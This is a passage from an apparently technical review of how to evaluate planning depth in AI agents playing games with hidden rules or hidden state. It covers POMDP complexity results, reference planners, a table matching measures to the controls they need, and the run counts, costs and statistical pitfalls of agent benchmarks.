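Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this difference between visible and hidden states holds in general. When the state is visible, a planner can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. When the state is partly hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is one in this class that is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A polynomial-time method for exact planning with hidden state would therefore make every problem in PSPACE solvable in polynomial time, which researchers consider very unlikely but have not ruled out.

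Nearly optimal plans are also hard to compute. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a plan within a fixed percentage of the best one for every problem, unless all of PSPACE is solvable in polynomial time. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation is simpler, but the best one is also hard to find and may do far worse than a policy with memory.

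These results concern the worst case. Lusena and colleagues point out that fast methods can still find good plans for many individual problems, and mention a maze for which one bit of memory is enough. The theorems alone therefore don't establish that a particular test is too hard to solve.

The computation for visible states is polynomial in the number of states, so it can still be very large when there are many states. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives a figure of about $|S|^2|A|$ operations for each step of lookahead, with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. A game with 30 independent on-off switches has about a billion states, even though its rules may fit on one page.

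### Two exceptions and their conditions

Planning becomes easier if every observation reveals enough about the state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, require that any two different beliefs $b$ and $b'$ predict sufficiently different observations:

$$\lVert M^\top b - M^\top b' \rVert_1 \;\ge\; \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1.$$

Here $M$ lists the probability of each observation in each state, and $\gamma$ is the share of the difference between the beliefs that must remain visible in the observations. In the Tiger problem, the signal is right 85% of the time, so $\gamma$ is 0.7. This requirement can fail even when every pair of states looks different, because two mixtures of states could still predict the same observations.

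Under this condition, a mistaken belief corrects itself quickly, so the planner can rely on recent observations and ignore older ones. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, $O$ observations, $H$ steps and a permitted shortfall of $\varepsilon$, the computing time is at most

$$H\,(OA)^{\,C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. This is quasipolynomial time, in which the exponent grows with the problem, but only logarithmically. A simple example is $n^{\log_2 n}$. For $n = 100$, it equals about $2 \times 10^{13}$, compared with $10^6$ for $n^3$ and $10^{30}$ for $2^n$.

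Such a guarantee can be useless for a small game. With ten states, ten observations, four actions, ten steps, a $\gamma$ of 0.5, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and a $C$ of 1, the bound is about $10^{178}$. There are only $40^{10}$, or about $10^{16}$, possible histories to list. The theorem describes how the amount of computation grows in large problems and doesn't provide a practical reference planner. Golowich and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time method exists even under their condition if a common conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems is true.

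Hidden rules usually violate the condition. Two rule sets can produce identical pictures until the agent tests the difference between them, which makes $\gamma$ zero. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) uses a weaker condition that some games with hidden rules meet. A game is $\rho$-decodable if some method of guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least $\rho$ in every state.

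Suppose the whole board is visible and the only unknown is which of five rule sets applies. Each observation is then consistent with at most five states, so a random guess among them is right at least a fifth of the time, and $\rho$ is at least 0.2. In ForageWorld, the agent sees only a small window, so each observation is consistent with a very large number of maps and $\rho$ is close to zero.

The method works because repeated guesses are very likely to include a correct one. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the probability that at least one of 21 independent guesses is right is over 99%. The planner can't identify the correct guess, but it can keep a probability for each possible time since the last one and combine these with its observations since then. The exponent in the computing time is proportional to $1/\rho$. In the example with ten states, a $\rho$ of 0.5 gives a main term of about $10^{42}$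 if the unspecified constants are 1, which is still far more computation than listing the histories requires.

Dobson and colleagues also show that an evaluator can calculate the best $\rho$ for a game in polynomial time, whereas calculating the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard. The evaluator could therefore use $\rho$ to compare how much two versions of a small game hide. Both theorems assume that the planner knows the probabilities of all transitions and observations. For a game with hidden rules, the planner would need a complete list of candidate rules and a probability for each, which a newcomer doesn't have.

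### References that evaluators can afford

The most reliable substitute is a world small enough to solve completely. Laidlaw and colleagues solved their 155 benchmark environments, some of which have more than 100 million states, though they had to shorten some episodes to keep the number of states manageable. For the path puzzles in Witness, Ning and colleagues wrote a program that lists every path from start to goal that doesn't cross itself and checks each against the rules. This works only on small boards, because the number of such paths between opposite corners grows from 8,512 on a grid of 5 by 5 points to about 576 million on one of 7 by 7.

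Full enumeration gives the shortest solution, but not how far ahead an agent must plan to find it. Small puzzles may also be solvable by luck or habit. Ning and colleagues discarded 97% of candidate levels, mostly because random play could solve them or they had too many solutions. The shortest solution is too strict a standard for a player who doesn't yet know the rules. On the first five levels, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.6 relative to people who had to discover the rules and 21.2 relative to the shortest solutions.

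When a game is too large to solve from the start, a program may still be able to prove that a position is lost. In LongPuzzleBench, Zhang and colleagues did this with exhaustive search for Nut and Bolt. For Bolt Unscrew, they used a simpler check that reports a dead end when no screw can move to another hole. This check can detect the failure late, because a level may become unsolvable several moves before the last legal move. Exhaustive search can identify the move that made the level unsolvable if the evaluator records every position.

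Counting dead ends is a poor way to compare players. In Bolt Unscrew, the human player reached one in 52 of 69 attempts (75%), and the agents in 173 of 439 (39%). Yet the human eventually solved every level, and no agent did. The human kept retrying the hard levels, which produced more dead ends. A more informative comparison starts every player from the same solvable position, a known number of moves before the loss becomes visible.

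Comparing runs from the same position requires the game to restore that position exactly. The evaluator can then run the agent from there many times, or change one thing, such as a reward several steps ahead, and compare the agent's next moves. The agent's memory has to be the same in both runs, and an agent placed in an unfamiliar position may play differently from one that reached it by itself. A test of a single change can also miss a problem that builds up over many moves. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one wasteful move in Maze Paint with a move from a shortest solution, the completion rates for the two conditions were 3 of 27 runs and 4 of 27. They infer that the damage accumulates over many moves, but with so few runs, a difference of 20 percentage points could have gone undetected.

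For games with hidden state, a sampling planner keeps a collection of states that fit the observations so far. It simulates the future from randomly chosen states in this collection and takes the action with the best average result. The evaluator has to supply a simulator and initial probabilities for the hidden states. A perfect player would average at least as much as the planner, but the planner's score doesn't show how much more. The planner can also overlook rare events. If an outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a thousand random simulations will miss it 37% of the time. An agent that beats the planner may therefore still plan poorly.

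Some planners save computation by treating the most likely state as certain. They are unsuitable for judging information gathering, because they assign no value to observations that would reduce uncertainty. In Tiger, such a planner would open a door without listening and lose 45 points on average.

A planner that sees the hidden state and knows all the rules gives an upper bound on the average score, since no agent with less information can do better on average. However, this bound may be far above what an agent without that information can achieve. In the version of Tiger with a way out and three actions, the fully informed planner earns 10 points, while the best possible player without that information earns 2.975. Hidden rules have the same effect. If a yellow or a blue key might open the corridor's door and there is time to try only one, an informed planner always succeeds, while an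 agent that plans perfectly but doesn't know the rule succeeds half the time. An evaluator who expected that agent to match the informed planner would count half of its games as planning failures.

The evaluator can instead run the informed planner alongside a sampling planner that has the same observations as the agent. The best achievable score lies between their averages, apart from sampling error. An agent that scores below the sampling planner could have done better, but a score between the two averages doesn't show whether the agent could have improved. For hidden rules, the sampling planner also needs a list of candidate rules. This list gives it an advantage over an agent that lacks the hypothesis that keys might matter, unless the agent receives the same list.

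Human baselines don't require any calculation, and people face the same uncertainty as the agent. But they measure what some people achieved rather than how far ahead anyone planned, and they depend on who those people were. Battleday and colleagues recruited many of their DiG-bench players through academic contacts and puzzle communities, and the human baseline required only one win per game, so it isn't a typical player's success rate. The LongPuzzleBench baseline comes from one person. In Witness, Opus 5 scored 356 when it was given the rules and its score wasn't capped, while a score of 100 would match people who had to discover the rules. Opus 5's score corresponds to roughly half as many actions as people needed, but it reflects knowing the rules in advance as well as planning.

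### Which measures work in which setting

The table shows where each measure can indicate how far ahead an agent plans. If a measure needs a control, the cell lists it. Controls listed under known rules also apply in the other columns.

| Measure | Known rules | Hidden rules | Changing rules | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode length | Unusable | Unusable | Unusable | Unusable |
| Success at several required depths | Usable | With the rules stated | With the new rule stated | With the exact belief supplied |
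| Action efficiency | With tasks of known required depth | With the rules stated | With the new rule stated | With the exact belief supplied |
| Search models fitted to moves | With several heuristics | With the rules the agent believes | With a new fit after each change | With search over beliefs |
| Cuts to written reasoning | With later verdicts on the deeper lines also cut | With the rules stated | With the new rule stated | With the exact belief supplied |
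| Varying the search budget | With the same trained network | With the true rules in the agent's model | With the current rules in the model | With the exact belief supplied |
| Probes and interventions | Usable | With a probe trained on informed runs | With a new probe after the change | With a comparison probe that sees only the present position |
| Rule-disclosure comparison | Unusable | With several required depths | With a separate announcement of the change | With several depths and the same view of the state |
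| Revaluation test | With one-way routes of several lengths | With a check of one-step predictions | With no further change before the test | With the agent's position shown |
| Recovery time after a change | Unusable | Unusable | With the new rule stated, at several depths | Unusable |
| Choosing to gather information | Unusable | With a safe way out and no exploration bonus | With a safe way out and no exploration bonus | With a safe way out and no exploration bonus |
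| Stated belief compared with action | Unusable | Unusable | Unusable | Unusable |
| Hidden state compared with visible state | Unusable | Unusable | Unusable | With the exact belief as a middle condition |
| Agreement with a reference planner | With planners of several depths | With the same candidate rules | With the same uncertainty about changes | With the same observations |
| Falling into dead ends | With starts at known distances from the loss | With the rules stated | With the new rule stated | With the exact belief supplied |

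Comparing an agent's stated belief with its action doesn't measure depth, but it can show whether a failure came from a false belief.

When the rules are stated and the state is visible, the evaluator can grade the tasks with an ordinary planner for known rules. The agent's own success rate with the rules stated is the baseline for its success rate with the rules hidden, so the comparison needs no other reference. Rule disclosure at several depths therefore takes much less computation than working out how a perfect player would play without knowing the rules at the start. Unlike probes, it also works with closed models.

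Supplying an exact belief is harder, but still easier than planning with it. The evaluator updates the probabilities only along the history that occurred, while an exact planner has to consider every history that could follow.

### How many runs are enough?

Each control adds at least one condition, which requires more runs. If an agent succeeds in 60% of runs with the rules and 40% without them, an evaluator needs about 95 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Testing whether the effect of the rules differs by 20 percentage points between two depths takes about 190 runs in each of four conditions, or 760 in total.

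Published benchmarks use far fewer runs. Ning and colleagues tested their rule cards with 40 runs per condition, which was ample for detecting the large improvement in Opus 5. Qwen3.8-27B gained only 2.1 points, which could easily be chance, since its average varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 5.0 without the card and 2.7 with it.

Most models in DiG-bench played each game only once. Across 70 games, that can be enough to reveal a large difference, such as the effect of the rules on Gemini. One run is too few to measure performance on a particular game, because an agent that wins half the time may look as if it always wins or always loses. Repeating each game and counting only the best result would overstate how often the agent wins. An agent with a 20% chance of winning each attempt has a 49% chance of winning at least once in three attempts.

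The cost of enough runs varies widely between models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their 384 main runs cost \$868 at list prices. Without code, GPT-6 Astra cost about \$8 per run and GPT-6 Luna about 22 cents, so 760 similar runs would cost roughly \$6,200 with Astra and \$170 with Luna. DiG-bench capped spending at \$200 per game for most of its closed models, so one pass through all 70 games could cost as much as \$14,000, and ten passes \$140,000. Retraining requires many GPU-hours. Ning and colleagues used about 950 to train Qwen once, so training ten fresh copies on a changed rule as a control would take about 9,500.

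Limits on spending or time can cause failures. DiG-bench counts a run that reaches its limit as a loss, and its limits were \$200 for Opus 5, \$100 for GPT-5.5 and 12 hours for several open models. LongPuzzleBench's one-hour limit includes the model's thinking time. In 160 runs without code, general-purpose models completed 84 objectives, gave up on 35 and ran out of time on 41. In 15 of those 41 runs, the agent had solved a level in the last 15 minutes, so it may have been slow rather than stuck. Evaluators should report timeouts separately and repeat some of them with a higher limit.

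Levels within a run are not independent observations either. Ning and colleagues report results out of 1,700 levels per model, from 85 runs of 20 levels each, but a run ends at the first unsolved level. If $N$ runs have $m$ levels each and results within a run have a correlation of $r$, they contain about as much information as

$$\frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent levels. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 1,700 levels are worth about 160. Even this is generous, because the 85 runs cover only 17 games. To estimate how an agent would do in new games, the evaluator should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole games, with all their runs and levels.

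Playing levels in sequence can also make small weaknesses look like an inability to plan far ahead. In LongPuzzleBench's ten-level objectives, Kimi K3 without code solved 92.6% of the levels it reached, but completed all ten in only four of eight runs. At that success rate, an agent would complete ten independent levels 46% of the time, which is enough to explain the low completion rate. To measure planning depth, an evaluator should start the agent separately at each level and explain the mechanics from earlier levels, so that one failure doesn't hide how the agent would have done on the rest.
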